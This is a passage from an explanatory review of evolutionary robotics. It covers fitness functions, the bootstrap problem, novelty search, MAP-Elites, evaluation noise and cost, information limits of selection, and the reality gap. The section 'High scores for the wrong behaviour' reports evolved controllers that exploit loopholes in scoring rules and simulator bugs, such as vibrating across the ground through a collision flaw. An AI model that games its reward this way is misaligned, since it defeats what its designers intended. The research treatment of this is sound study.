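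A robot could still have earned points by circling in the middle of the box, but if it never recharged, it lived for only 50 of the 150 actions and could not score more than a third, however fast it went. Floreano and Mondada estimated that the best achievable score was about 0.7, which a robot could only approach by recharging. A robot lost a few actions' worth of points by visiting the charger, but could then run for up to 50 more actions.

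The robot running the best controller of the last generation crossed the box at nearly full speed, turned sharply at the walls, and usually made three or four such turns before heading for the charger. It arrived with about a tenth of its charge left, enough for less than two seconds of driving. It then turned round and left at once. When the experimenters started it from four places at equal distances from the charger, it avoided the black patch with a full battery and drove straight to it with a nearly empty one. With the lamps off, it drove much as usual until the battery ran low and then went round in circles in the middle of the box, probably because it had no light to steer by.

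Floreano and Mondada also recorded the internal units. Once the battery was low, one unit's activity rose steadily until the robot reached the charger. It also varied with the robot's position and the direction it faced, which they interpret as a rough map of the arena. Nobody had designed these responses. A second run from different starting weights reached similar performance in 150 generations.

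From a few positions, the robot missed the charger when it started from rest, usually by a few millimetres, but could reach it if it was already moving. Small obstacles caused much more trouble. The robot never learned to return to the charger regularly if obstacles were present from the beginning. When the experimenters added them only after it had learned to find the charger, the best controllers could reach it from very few starting points, even after almost 1,000 hours of evolution.

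The designers put their knowledge of the solution into the environment. They placed a light above the charger, gave the robot a battery gauge and a floor sensor, and made lifetime depend on charge. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that sensors, environments and starting conditions also carry the designer's knowledge, but they classify only the fitness function. They class both Khepera formulas as behavioural, so their scheme doesn't show what changed between the two experiments.

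Floreano and Mondada proposed going further and selecting robots only by how long they lived. In this box, that would have favoured a robot that parked on the charger, so the term for speed was necessary. The 150-action limit was there partly to cut such parking short.

### When no controller scores

The homing robots could score a few points from the first generation, because any robot that moved in open space got some. Many tasks give no points for such simple behaviour. If the score is the number of objects a robot has carried to a nest, a population of random controllers will probably all score zero. Selection then cannot favour any controller over another, and evolution does not start, which is known as the bootstrap problem.

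Suppose that one random controller in 100,000 scores at all. A population of 100 then has about a one in 1,000 chance of containing such a controller. With no scores to select on, each generation is roughly a new random sample, so the average wait is about 1,000 generations. At 29 seconds per controller, as in the first Khepera experiment, that would take more than a month, and there is a 37% chance that no controller will have scored by then. Even when one does score, the wait starts again if it isn't chosen as a parent or if mutation spoils its copies.

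Such small probabilities arise easily. If a task has three independent steps, and a random controller has a one in 50 chance of completing each, it has a one in 125,000 chance of completing all three. But if the fitness function rewarded the first step alone, about two controllers in the first population of 100 would succeed. Most remedies for the bootstrap problem exploit this difference.

Researchers can change the fitness function in stages. At Sussex in 1994, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff hung a camera from a moving frame over an arena and evolved a controller that approached a triangular target on a white wall and avoided a rectangular one. According to Nelson and colleagues, the first function rewarded distance from the wall opposite the target, which only required the camera to move the right way across the arena. The second rewarded closeness to a single target. The third used both shapes,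 rewarding closeness to the triangle and distance from the rectangle. Each stage ran for 20 generations, and the second and third began with descendants of the best controller from the stage before.

This works if the designer can identify the right stages, but for a hard task there is no guarantee that anyone can work out a suitable sequence. The designer also determines the order in which the controller acquires its abilities, as well as what counts as success.

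A second remedy is to keep the fitness function and make the early environments easier. In a simulated task, a robot had to find a peg, pick it up and drop it outside the arena. Its score was

F = t_max − t_finish

so it earned more for finishing sooner and nothing for partial progress. For the first 100 generations the robot started with the peg already in its gripper and only had to drive out and let go. For the next 400 the peg lay directly in front of it. For the last 100 the robot started at a random position. The best controllers could then do the whole task. The designer had to know that gripping comes before carrying, but not how the robot should search or steer. An earlier experiment on almost the same task had used an elaborate scoring procedure that, according to Nelson and colleagues, allowed only one overall solution to evolve. That experiment had also shown its controllers working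 on a real robot, which the staged one did not.

The third approach starts with a helpful score and drops it once it is no longer needed. In his 2003 dissertation, *Competitive Relative Performance and Fitness Selection for Evolutionary Robotics*, Nelson evolved robots to play capture the flag. Two teams of two robots searched a maze, and the first robot to reach the other team's marker won the game. Both robots on a team ran copies of the same neural network, which had 150 sensor inputs and eventually about 5,000 connections. A random network of this kind almost never wins.

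Each controller played two games per generation. If it won at least one, it received a positive score that depended only on results: 3 points for two wins, 1 for a win and a draw, and 0.5 for a win and a loss. If it won neither, it received a score of zero or less:

F = −α(D − d) − penalties, when d < D

Here d is the distance travelled by the team's best robot, D is half the length of the maze, and α is a constant. The penalties were for getting stuck and for sending the motors commands beyond their range. A robot that covered distance D lost nothing under the first term, and going further brought no extra reward.

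Any controller that won a game therefore outranked any that had not, even if it won by running into the marker by accident. The higher-ranked half of the population reproduced, so the travel score stopped affecting selection once half the controllers were winning games, and Nelson did not have to choose when to drop it.

In one run held entirely in the hardest maze, no controller won any of the 2,000 games in the first 25 generations. Wins alone would have given no basis for choosing between controllers during that time. Wins then slowly became more common, and after about generation 300 they were the main factor in selection.

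To see whether the second score added anything, Nelson replayed one starting position with the best controllers from different generations of another run. At generations 250 and 350 the robots drove around the maze indefinitely without getting stuck, but found no markers. By then the travel score could not improve them further. From generation 450 they won, apparently by following walls on one side. In a separate test of 240 games in a difficult maze against a controller Nelson had written by hand, the best controller of generation 50 won 14 and lost 139. By generation 450 the evolved controller won 103 and lost 89.

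This run had used a series of seven mazes of increasing difficulty. Nelson compared the series with evolution in the hardest maze alone, running each with two ways of choosing opponents. The populations that started in the easier mazes began winning sooner, but after 450 generations all four populations were getting about 20 wins per generation. Because a run took three to four weeks, he ran each of the four conditions only once and could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either method. The two-mode score was enough to get evolution started without easier mazes.

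Competition also made the task harder as the population improved, without anyone revising the fitness function. But a score against other evolving robots is relative, so a controller can win more often because its opponents have become worse. Nelson therefore needed the hand-written opponent to measure progress.

### When a rising score leads to a dead end

A fitness function can give a clear signal from the first generation and still fail. Suppose a robot has to reach a target behind a wall, and its score is its final closeness to the target. A robot that drives up to the wall scores better than one that drives away from the target towards the gap in the wall, so selection eliminates the robots that have begun to take the right route. Such a fitness function is called deceptive because the score rises along a path that leads away from the best solution.

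Staged tasks can get round a gap if the designer knows where it is. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) sought a method that did not need this knowledge, and proposed ignoring the goal. Their algorithm, novelty search, gives the highest scores to controllers that do something no earlier controller has done.

The experimenter first chooses a way to describe behaviour, such as the robot's final position. A controller's novelty is then

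ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past ones. The algorithm adds a controller to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold. In the maze experiments, dist was the squared distance between final positions. A robot that finished 2 units from all its nearest neighbours would score 4, and one that finished 20 units away would score 400, wherever the target was. The first robot to drive into a dead end gets a high score. Once many others have finished there, the dead end is worth almost nothing, and the robots that do best are those that end up somewhere else.

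Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in two walled mazes, both with dead ends close to the target. The robots had six distance sensors and four sensors that showed the target's direction. Their controllers were neural networks that started small and gained units and connections as they evolved. One version of the algorithm selected for closeness to the target, another selected for novelty, and a third assigned scores at random. Everything else was the same, and each run had up to 250,000 evaluations. In a later test, they removed two outer walls from the hard maze.

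| Maze | Selecting on novelty | Selecting on closeness | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, selecting on closeness worked but took three times as long, averaging about 56,000 evaluations against 18,000. In the hard maze it did no better than choosing parents at random, even though most people would consider closeness a sensible fitness function. (A later passage in the paper reports 4 successes for closeness in the hard maze.)

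Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so the success counts show how badly a reasonable score can fail, but not how often this happens in practice. But selecting on closeness solved the medium maze every time, despite its dead ends. The paper also reports that novelty search evolved two-legged walkers that went significantly further than those selected for distance. Selecting for distance can favour robots that fall forwards as far as possible, which is probably not a step towards walking.

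The open maze shows the weakness of novelty search. With two outer walls removed, a robot could score highly by wandering into empty space in a slightly different direction each time. The enclosed maze had prevented this by limiting the places where a robot could finish. Once a population had reached all the easy ones, the remaining new places were along the route to the target.

### An archive of different solutions

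Novelty search also doesn't favor a good walker over a bad one if both end up in the same place. Quality-diversity algorithms bring back the fitness function, but use it only to compare controllers that behave similarly. They search for a large collection of controllers that behave differently from each other, each as good as possible for its kind.

The best-known of these algorithms is MAP-Elites, which *Time to Play* (2025) credits to Mouret and Clune in 2015. The experimenter picks a few measurable features of behaviour and divides the range of each into intervals, forming a grid. As *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes it, the algorithm places an initial set of random solutions in the grid, then repeatedly picks a stored solution at random, mutates it and tests the result. The test gives the new solution a fitness score and a cell in the grid. The algorithm stores it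 in that cell if the cell is empty or holds a solution with a lower score.

A controller therefore competes only with others that behave like it. In the example of the target behind a wall, a robot that drives towards the gap scores poorly overall, but it keeps its place if no other robot has reached that area with a better score. The algorithm can keep this robot without predicting that it will be useful, and the robot's descendants can then go through the gap.

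An archive can also be useful after evolution has finished. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune, Tarapore and Mouret, 2015) showed this with a six-legged robot. The researchers used MAP-Elites in simulation to build an archive of walking gaits, classified by the share of time each leg spent on the ground. Dividing each leg's share into five levels gives 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. They then damaged the real robot's legs, and it tried gaits from the archive. After each trial, it revised its estimates for similar gaits, and in under two minutes it found one that worked. A conventional run would have produced only the best gait for an undamaged robot. The archive also held thousands of gaits that were slightly slower on six good legs, including some that relied very little on the broken leg.

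Quality-diversity search has since become an established branch of the field, and *Time to Play* describes MAP-Elites as one of its most widely used algorithms. Researchers have extended it from controllers to whole robots. *Generation of Diverse and Functional Robot Designs using Superquadrics Parametrisation and Quality-Diversity* (2026) reports nearly 4,000 unique designs from a single run, which varied the shape of the chassis and the placement of the working parts. The paper notes that MAP-Elites is well known for needing many evaluations and often a lot of computing power, since filling thousands of cells with good solutions takes more tests than finding one. The run was practical because a quick test showed how well each design could move. New variants of the method were still appearing in late 2026. One, described in *From Admission to Retention* (2026), tries to predict which offspring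 will be durable.

The main objection is that somebody has to decide which behaviours count as different, and this decision requires designer knowledge. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that the measure of novelty has to suit the task and that it biases the search. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) likewise says that expert users set the features in MAP-Elites. Final position was a very good choice for a maze, where the task is to reach a particular place. If the same robots had been described by their average wheel speed, the search would probably have produced robots that moved at different speeds but still ended up in dead ends.

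Experiments can partly show how much knowledge this takes. Lehman and Stanley tried several descriptions of the robot's behaviour in the hard maze. Recording its position 200 times during a trial, which gives 400 numbers instead of two, made no significant difference. Dividing the maze into a grid and recording only the final square also worked, although the search took about three times as long with a four-by-four grid. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the target, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. That description does not distinguish a robot in a dead end from one equally far from the target on the correct route, so if the search has already found the first, the second can score low for novelty.

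So the designer did not need to be precise, but had to choose a description that kept the useful intermediate steps distinct. This takes less knowledge than writing a fitness function for the same maze, since a designer can know that position matters without knowing the route. What to record is much less obvious for a robot arm that has to grasp unfamiliar objects. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) uses a version of MAP-Elites that gives priority to successful solutions, and identifies the main difficulty as finding a combination of success condition, fitness function and behaviour description that yields a large and varied archive. Because this normally takes an expert, the paper samples many possible fitness functions and descriptions instead of relying on one person's choice.

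## What an evaluation costs and how much it tells

Tournaments, novelty search and MAP-Elites all learn about a controller by letting it drive a robot for a while. The robot time that a run needs is therefore a product of four numbers:

time = population × generations × trials per controller × seconds per trial

For the first Khepera experiment this is 80 × 100 × 1 × 29 seconds, or 64 hours. Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the total, so a designer with fixed time who wants longer trials must use fewer controllers, generations or repeats.

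The homing run tested 24,000 controllers in ten days, an average of 36 seconds each. Floreano and Mondada report that a generation took about 45 minutes at first and progressively longer later, because robots that learned to recharge lived up to three times as long. They estimated that the run would have taken six years with a real battery, or a little over two hours per controller.

### Faster than real time

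Mataric and Cliff (1996), in *Challenges in Evolving Controllers for Physical Robots*, discussed whether evolution was feasible for physical robots. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, recounts their argument. Tests on a real robot happen in real time, and evolving even simple collision avoidance on the Khepera robot had taken nearly three days. At 39 minutes per generation, 10,000 generations would take nine months and a million would take 74 years. Jakobi adds that robots break, and that something has to put the robot back at the start, keep it powered and record its score without human help.

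A simulator avoids all this, but Mataric and Cliff doubted that it would stay fast. If controllers only work on the real robot when the simulator is detailed and carefully checked, then more complicated robots need more complicated simulators. Eventually the simulator runs no faster than the robot, or takes longer to build than it saves. Jakobi's answer was to simulate only the few features of the world that the behaviour depends on, using simple look-up tables. (Whether the resulting controllers work on a real robot is a separate problem.)

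Thirty years later, detailed simulators can still be slow. Leopardi and colleagues evolved their object-carrying robots in the Gazebo simulator on two desktop PCs. The table compares their running times with Khepera's.

| Run | Evaluations | Seconds per trial | Robot time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khepera, corridor | 8,000 | 29 | 2.7 days | 2.7 days |
| Khepera, homing | 24,000 | about 36 | 10 days | 10 days |
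| Gazebo, robot doing half the task | 10,000 | 60 | 7 days | about 2 days |
| Gazebo, robot doing the whole task | 10,000 | 240 | 28 days | about 10 days |

The simulated runs were only about three times faster than real time even though both PCs had recent graphics cards, so recent hardware alone does not guarantee fast simulation.

Simulators that run entirely on a graphics processor make a much bigger difference, because they can advance thousands of copies of a robot at once. A whole generation then takes about as long as one trial. Even if each trial still ran in real time, the first Khepera experiment would finish in 100 × 29 seconds, or 48 minutes. The generations must still run one after another, since each depends on the scores from the one before. Parallel hardware therefore favours large populations over long runs, but it doesn't reduce the number of evaluations a problem needs.

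Simulation has made some very large experiments possible. Mertan and Cheney (2025), in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, evolved a separate controller for each of 1,305,840 simulated robot bodies. With 20 controllers per generation and 300 generations per body, that is about 7.8 billion evaluations. A single Khepera would have needed about 7,200 years to run them.

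### Noise

Two trials of the same controller rarely give the same score. Floreano and Mondada's homing robot took very different paths even from the same starting point, because of sensor noise, friction with the floor and walls, and the state of its recurrent connections.

Suppose that one controller's scores vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that two controllers' true averages differ by 0.02. If each gets n trials, the standard error of the difference between their measured averages is

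0.1 × √(2/n)

For a gap of 0.02 to equal 1.96 standard errors, n must be 192. The table shows what fewer trials achieve. The last column assumes a population of 80 and Khepera's 29 seconds per trial.

| Trials per controller | Chance that the better one scores higher | Time per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 39 minutes |
| 10 | 67% | 6 hours |
| 19 | 73% | 12 hours |
| 100 | 92% | 2.7 days |
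| 192 | 97.5% | 5.2 days |

At 192 trials per controller, the corridor experiment would have taken 17 months. Even reaching the 73% that Harvey calculated for keeping the best genome in the population would take 19 trials with a gap this small.

Few experimenters repeat trials this many times, and during a run they are probably right not to. Under the usual model from animal breeding, the gain from one round of selection is proportional to the correlation between measured and true scores. If the true scores in a population have a standard deviation of 0.05, half that of the noise in a single trial, this correlation is 0.45 with one trial each and 0.85 with ten. Ten times as much testing therefore gives less than twice the gain. As long as mutation keeps supplying new variation, ten generations of single trials should produce more improvement than one generation with ten trials each.

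Experimenters can reduce noise with less evaluation time by giving every controller in a generation the same starting position. A difficult start then lowers all their scores, so it distorts the comparison between them less. The position should change between generations, or the population may adapt to it.

### Why the winner is overrated

Choosing one final controller is different, because the next generation cannot correct a mistake. When scores are noisy, the highest in a generation usually belongs to a controller that was both fairly good and lucky. The more controllers are tested, the luckier the winner is likely to be. Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, uses the standard result that the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies above the mean by an amount that grows with √(log N). For 100 draws, this amount is about 2.5 standard deviations.

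If 100 controllers all have a true score of 0.50 and the noise in one trial has a standard deviation of 0.1, the top one will score about 0.75. Its expected score on the next trial is still 0.50.

Suppose the true scores vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, as before. With one trial each, the top scorer's measured score averages about 0.78, but its true score averages only 0.56. The best controller in the population has a true score of about 0.63, and selection will usually miss it. With ten trials each, the top scorer's measured score averages 0.65 and its true score averages 0.61.

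Testing the winner again gives a fair estimate of its performance, because the new trials played no part in choosing it. Leopardi and colleagues did this with ten fresh trials for each team of evolved robots. An experimenter can also retest only the top few controllers, which takes much less time than repeating every trial.

Elitism makes the problem worse if the program stores old scores. A controller that once scored 0.78 by luck stays at the top, and a better one with a true score of 0.63 needs a very lucky trial to displace it. Retesting the elite in every generation prevents this, but sometimes a good controller is lost to a bad trial.

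### How many bits selection supplies

Even a score with no noise carries little information about how to improve a controller. The homing robot had twelve inputs and took up to 150 actions per trial, so a trial could produce 1,800 readings. The genetic algorithm reduced these to one number, and selection used that number only to decide how many copies of the controller to make.

It is possible to put a limit on what those copies can achieve. If the program keeps the best 1 in k genomes, each survivor leaves k offspring on average, where without selection it would have left one. After T generations, any given kind of genome can therefore be at most k^T times as common as mutation alone would have made it. Each doubling counts as one bit of information, so selection supplies at most

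log₂ k bits per generation

to a lineage that only mutates. The essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives a biological example. If two parents have 16 children and two survive, the survivors are 1 in 8, and the limit is 3 bits.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, reach the same quantity from a more general measure, which they call the cost of selection:

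C = Σ x w log₂ w

Here x is the share of the population with a given genome, and w is that genome's fitness relative to the average. When only the best 1 in k breed, and they breed equally, they have w = k and the rest have w = 0, so C = log₂ k.

Specifying each weight in a network of about 100 weights to within a sixteenth of its range takes 4 bits, or 400 bits for the whole network. Keeping the best fifth of the population supplies at most 2.3 bits per generation, so selection needs at least 172 generations to specify the network. In practice it will need more, because most generations supply less than the maximum. Noise alone can remove nearly all of the information. A two-way comparison that favours the better controller 56% of the time provides only about 0.009 bits of information on which one is better.

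Floreano and Mondada's second run evolved the homing network, whose genome had 102 numbers, in 150 generations. If their rescaled roulette wheel gave the best genome two expected copies, which is a common setting, then selection supplied at most about 150 bits, or 1.5 bits per number, ignoring the small amount of crossover. That is too little to specify the weights precisely, so many different sets of weights must produce homing.

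### Where the rest of the information goes

Most of the information in a generation's scores never reaches any single lineage. Ranking 100 controllers takes 525 bits, because there are 100! possible orders, but recording which 20 survive takes only 69 bits. Each surviving lineage gets 2.3 of those bits, because it inherits from one parent and carries no information about what happened to the others.

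Algorithms that use only the ranking also ignore how far apart the scores were. *Information Utilization Ratio in Heuristic Optimization Algorithms* (2016) proves that if such an algorithm ranks λ evaluations per generation and ignores earlier ones, it can use at most a fraction (log λ)/H of the information in the scores, where H is the information in one score. With 100 evaluations per generation and 20 bits per score, that is at most a third.

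Recombination can bring good genes from separate lineages together in one offspring, and so recover some of the information those lineages have gained. The physicist David MacKay calculated that with mutation alone, a population gains up to roughly 1 bit per generation, which is the value of log₂ k when half the offspring survive. With recombination, it can gain on the order of √G bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome in bits. That is about 10 bits for a genome of 100 bits and about 100 for one of 10,000.

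MacKay assumed that each gene contributes to fitness independently of the others. This assumption fits neural networks poorly, because a strong connection from a sensor may be useful or disastrous depending on the weights further along. His figure is therefore probably too optimistic for robot controllers.

Hledík and colleagues proved a looser limit that doesn't need his assumption. The information in a population as a whole can grow by at most N times the cost of selection per generation, where N is the population size, or by 2N times the cost if selection picks two parents for each offspring. A population gets near this limit only when selection acts weakly on each gene. When selection is strong enough to fix a gene in one generation, the population gains only one bit per unit of cost. They also point out that N is the number of fitness evaluations in a genetic algorithm, so raising the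 limit by increasing N requires more evaluations. Stronger selection doesn't avoid this, because too much of it uses up diversity.

Mutation also destroys information, which limits how much a population can hold. Watkins imagines a geneticist in prison who sends a message by selectively breeding flies, and asks how much a colleague outside could read from one fly's genome. If u is the mutation rate per gene, this capacity grows at most as (log N)/u without recombination. With recombination, it can grow as 1/u², provided that genomes are long and the population is larger than about 1/(4u), which is 25 at a mutation rate of 1%. The speed-limit essay originally argued for a much lower limit, but its addendum reports that a simulation with recombination did not match the argument, and that Wei Dai's version of the program also gave an inverse-square law. Watkins' model and MacKay's have the same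 weakness when applied to robots, because in both of them each gene counts separately towards the score.

All these limits leave out the knowledge present before selection starts. Building a walking controller from a rhythm generator, with the same weights for every leg, already excludes most useless controllers. A simulator also contributes knowledge, since its physics and the situations it includes determine what each trial can reveal. The starting point can matter most. Specifying a billion weights from scratch at 4 bits each would take at least 600 million generations, even if only the best of 100 controllers bred each time. If the weights come from a trained network, selection only has to supply the changes, which may need very few bits.

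### One robot for the whole job, or two for half each

Everything that evolves shares a fixed number of evaluations, so if a task needs two kinds of robot, each kind gets only some of the evaluations. Leopardi and colleagues studied this trade-off twice in 2026.

The task was modelled on leafcutter ants. Robots had to carry objects from a source area, down a slope and across a cache area to a nest. An object released on the slope slid into the cache. A generalist robot did the whole job, while specialists split it. A dropper released objects on the slope, and a collector took them from the cache to the nest.

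In the March study, each of the three behaviours evolved separately in three runs, with one robot in the arena and a single trial per genome. The fitness score was the number of objects, out of seven, that reached the right area. Generalists took about 30 generations to score consistently, because they started far from the objects and got nothing for moving towards them. After 100 generations, the best generalists averaged 5 objects, the best droppers 4 and the best collectors 4.7.

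Leopardi and colleagues then tested the robots in pairs, and two generalists beat every pair of specialists. In a specialist pair, the collector can only deliver what the dropper has sent down, and each object must be found and picked up twice. The robots had also evolved alone, so a specialist that wandered out of its own area met situations it had never been tested in.

Two of the collectors had earned the same fitness score, based on the number of objects delivered. But when each was paired with the best dropper, one made the best specialist pair and the other made the worst. The better collector covered the whole cache, while the other drove in circles on one side of it.

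The dropper and collector together had twice as many trials as the generalist, but their trials lasted one minute each and the generalist's lasted four, so they had half as much simulated time. Leopardi and colleagues nevertheless describe this as a comparison under the same limited budget. With three runs of each behaviour, the study can't show whether more testing would have reversed the result.

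Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues (2026) addressed that question in the June follow-up, *The Evaluation Cost of Task Specialization in Evolutionary Multi-Robot Systems*. They moved the task to a different simulator, made all trials 60 seconds long and evolved the robots in teams. Generalists evolved for 5,000 generations, and droppers and collectors for 2,500 each. The population was 96, with five runs for each behaviour and team size. A single generalist run took 480,000 trials, or 333 days of simulated time, and all the runs together took about 36 years.

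At various points, the researchers took the best controllers found so far and gave each team 20 new trials. The paper gives its budget in generations, which the table converts to trials.

| Robots in team | Generalists at least as good up to | The same in trials | Specialists significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 generations | 96,000 | at 2,500 generations, but not at every larger budget |
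| 4 | 300 | 28,800 | consistently from 800 |
| 6 | 100 | 9,600 | at the crossover, but not at every larger budget |
| 8 | 30 | 2,880 | consistently from 60 |

The March result fits this pattern. Its teams had two robots and its runs stopped at 100 generations, far short of the point where specialists caught up in June. The March and June experiments used different simulators and robots, so specialists might have caught up at a different point, but more testing could well have changed the winner.

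Larger teams needed much less testing before specialisation became an advantage. In three of the runs with eight robots, the generalists divided the work among themselves. Robots that started near the source acted as droppers and those that started further down as collectors, although they all had the same network and the fitness function rewarded only deliveries to the target.

### Judging a body too early

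When evolution changes the robot's body as well as its controller, a single evaluation is even harder to interpret. A new body may score badly because its design is poor or because its controller doesn't suit it yet.

Mertan and Cheney measured how often this misleads selection. Their robots were soft, two-dimensional and made of up to nine blocks in a three-by-three grid. Some blocks were rigid, some were soft, and others could expand and contract. Each robot had to cross flat ground as fast as possible, controlled by a neural network with 1,417 parameters. They evolved controllers for every viable body to estimate how well each body could perform.

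They then compared the ranking of bodies in each generation of controller evolution with the final ranking. For the whole set of bodies, the early ranks gave some indication of the final ones, since many bodies could hardly move under any controller. Among the best bodies, the correlation was about zero in the early generations, because some learned quickly and others needed a long time. Part of this drop is a statistical effect, since correlations are lower within a narrow group. But a search has to choose between these bodies to find an excellent one.

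The final ranking of the top bodies was also uncertain. After 300 generations of controller evolution, the best body scored 2.35. Longer runs later found better controllers for 94,201 of the bodies, and the highest score rose to 5.87.

Mertan and Cheney used this map to test three algorithms that evolve body and controller together, running each 100 times for 10,000 generations. They counted a body as near-optimal if its potential lay in the top 30% of the range of scores, and 308 bodies met this standard. MAP-Elites found one in 22 runs, an algorithm that protects younger lineages from older ones in 17, and one designed to protect newly changed bodies in 13. In 38 of the MAP-Elites runs, the search ended on a body that changing one block would have improved. The same happened in 78 and 57 runs of the other two algorithms, respectively.

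The cause was mostly the evaluation. A mutated body inherited a controller that had evolved for its parent's body, so its score fell by much more than the difference between the two bodies' potential. Selection then often discarded bodies that would have turned out better. When Mertan and Cheney used each body's estimated potential as its fitness score in the age-based algorithm, the algorithm consistently found near-optimal bodies with half the population and a tenth of the generations. That comparison leaves out the billions of evaluations it took to estimate the potentials.

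Fully training a controller for each body before judging that body takes a lot of computation and doesn't always produce the best controller. Mertan and Cheney took the five best bodies and evolved controllers for each from scratch, in ten runs of 10,000 generations. For two of the five, they estimate a chance of less than 1% that such a run would match the controller that had evolved along with a changing body. They suggest that working in a series of different bodies had helped those controllers get past dead ends.

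## High scores for the wrong behaviour

Mertan and Cheney's algorithms threw away good robot bodies by testing them too early. The opposite error, in which a controller gets a high score for behaviour that nobody wanted, is also common. Repeating the test exposes a lucky trial but not this error, because a robot that earns points through a gap in the scoring rule will earn them again.

Selection acts only on scores, so it favours any behaviour that scores highly, intended or not. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of such results and points out that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task.

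A loophole can be rare and still turn up, because a run tries so many variants. If each new variant has an independent probability p of hitting one, the chance that at least one of M variants does so is

1 − (1 − p)^M

Suppose each evaluation has an independent one in 100,000 chance of finding a controller that exploits a flaw in the scoring rule. The first Khepera experiment made 8,000 evaluations, so it had an 8% chance of finding at least one. The homing run made 24,000, for a 21% chance, and Leopardi and colleagues' longest generalist runs made 480,000 each, for a 99% chance. An engineer who tried 50 controllers by hand would have a one in 2,000 chance, and would probably conclude that the scoring rule was sound.

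If a single controller that exploits a loophole survives, its descendants can take over the population within a few generations. The formula underestimates the chance of finding a loophole if partly exploiting it earns extra points, because selection then leads the population towards exploiting it fully.

### Controllers that depend on the simulator

Simulators make large values of M practical, but every simulator has inaccuracies. The reality gap is the loss of performance when a controller evolved in simulation runs on a physical robot. Even a randomly chosen controller would behave somewhat differently on the real machine, but selection widens this gap by favouring controllers whose scores the simulator's errors happen to raise.

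One case in the collection comes from Nick Cheney and his colleagues, who evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The population evolved tiny bodies whose lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate quickly across the ground.

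In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) measured the gap between simulation and reality on a four-legged robot. Its eight motors followed a fixed rhythm with only two adjustable parameters, and fitness was the distance covered in 10 seconds. Over ten runs, the best controllers averaged 1,294 mm in simulation and 411 mm on the real robot. The standard deviation of the real distances was 425 mm, more than their average, so it was hard to predict how well a controller would transfer.

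With two parameters, the researchers could map the whole range of controllers, using 5,500 trials on the real robot and 5,500 in the simulator. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one important peak. The two maps agreed on part of a single peak, where controllers covered more than 900 mm in both, about as far as hand-tuned gaits. Elsewhere the simulator was often badly wrong, mostly about slipping feet and unstable gaits.

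A more detailed simulator would help up to a point, but it would still contain errors for selection to find.

### Minimal simulations

Jakobi simulated only the features the behaviour depends on, both to close the reality gap and to save time. The designer decides in advance which features a controller can use and makes everything else useless to it.

1. List the interactions between robot and world that the behaviour needs, and model only those. Jakobi calls them the base set.
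2. The simulation will need other features simply in order to run. Vary these at random from trial to trial, so widely that no controller can rely on them and still score well every time.
3. Vary the base set slightly from trial to trial as well, so that controllers have to tolerate errors in the model.

Each controller's fitness is its average over several trials, which penalises any that do well only in some versions of the world. The variation should come between trials, because controllers can evolve to rely on noise that is always present. In 1995 Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey added more noise to a simulator than the real robot had, and kept it at the same level throughout. Controllers evolved that used the noise, and they failed on the real robot.

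Jakobi's first test was a memory task for Khepera. The robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side, and had to turn towards that side when it reached a T-junction. The simulator took about 300 lines of code and contained no T-junction. Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm, so almost everywhere in a T-shaped maze they give the same readings as in a plain corridor. The simulator sent the robot along one endless corridor, then turned it 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of another.

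The simulator's main flaw was behind the robot, where it had a continuous wall but the real maze had an opening. Jakobi therefore made the readings from that stretch of wall unreliable by setting them to maximum in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. He also varied the corridor's width and length, the robot's starting angle and the length of the lit section. For the third step, he varied the range of the sensors and made the wheels drift.

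A run simulated about 17 months of driving in four hours on a 1990s workstation, roughly 3,000 times faster than real time. Jakobi then tested a typical evolved controller on a real Khepera, in corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide, and it turned the right way in all 60 trials. The 11 cm corridor was narrower than any he had simulated, as the simulated range started at 13 cm.

Jakobi's second test used the Sussex robot that had to approach a triangle and avoid a rectangle. The controllers evolved on the real machine in 1994 had been about 80% reliable in suitable lighting, and failed if someone opened the blinds. Jakobi's colleagues had since hung flashing lamps over the arena, and those controllers failed completely under them. In his simulator, pixels showing a white shape had a brightness of 14 or 15, those showing a black wall had anything from 0 to 13, and those showing the floor or ceiling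 could have any value. The way values changed within these ranges differed from trial to trial. Under the real flashing lamps, the evolved controller reached the triangle in 195 of 200 trials. One of the five failures happened when Jakobi's body blocked the light.

All this randomness makes it harder to evolve a controller. Jakobi began with the 1994 networks and genetic algorithm, but run after run produced no reliable controller. He had to change both, so the improvement over 1994 can't be credited to the simulator alone. The successful run took nearly 6,000 generations.

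Jakobi's eight-legged robot, which has sixteen motors, is very hard to simulate properly because its legs can collide, pull against each other or let the belly drag. Jakobi observed in *Running Across the Reality Gap* that none of this happens when the robot walks well, and so left these effects out of the simulation.

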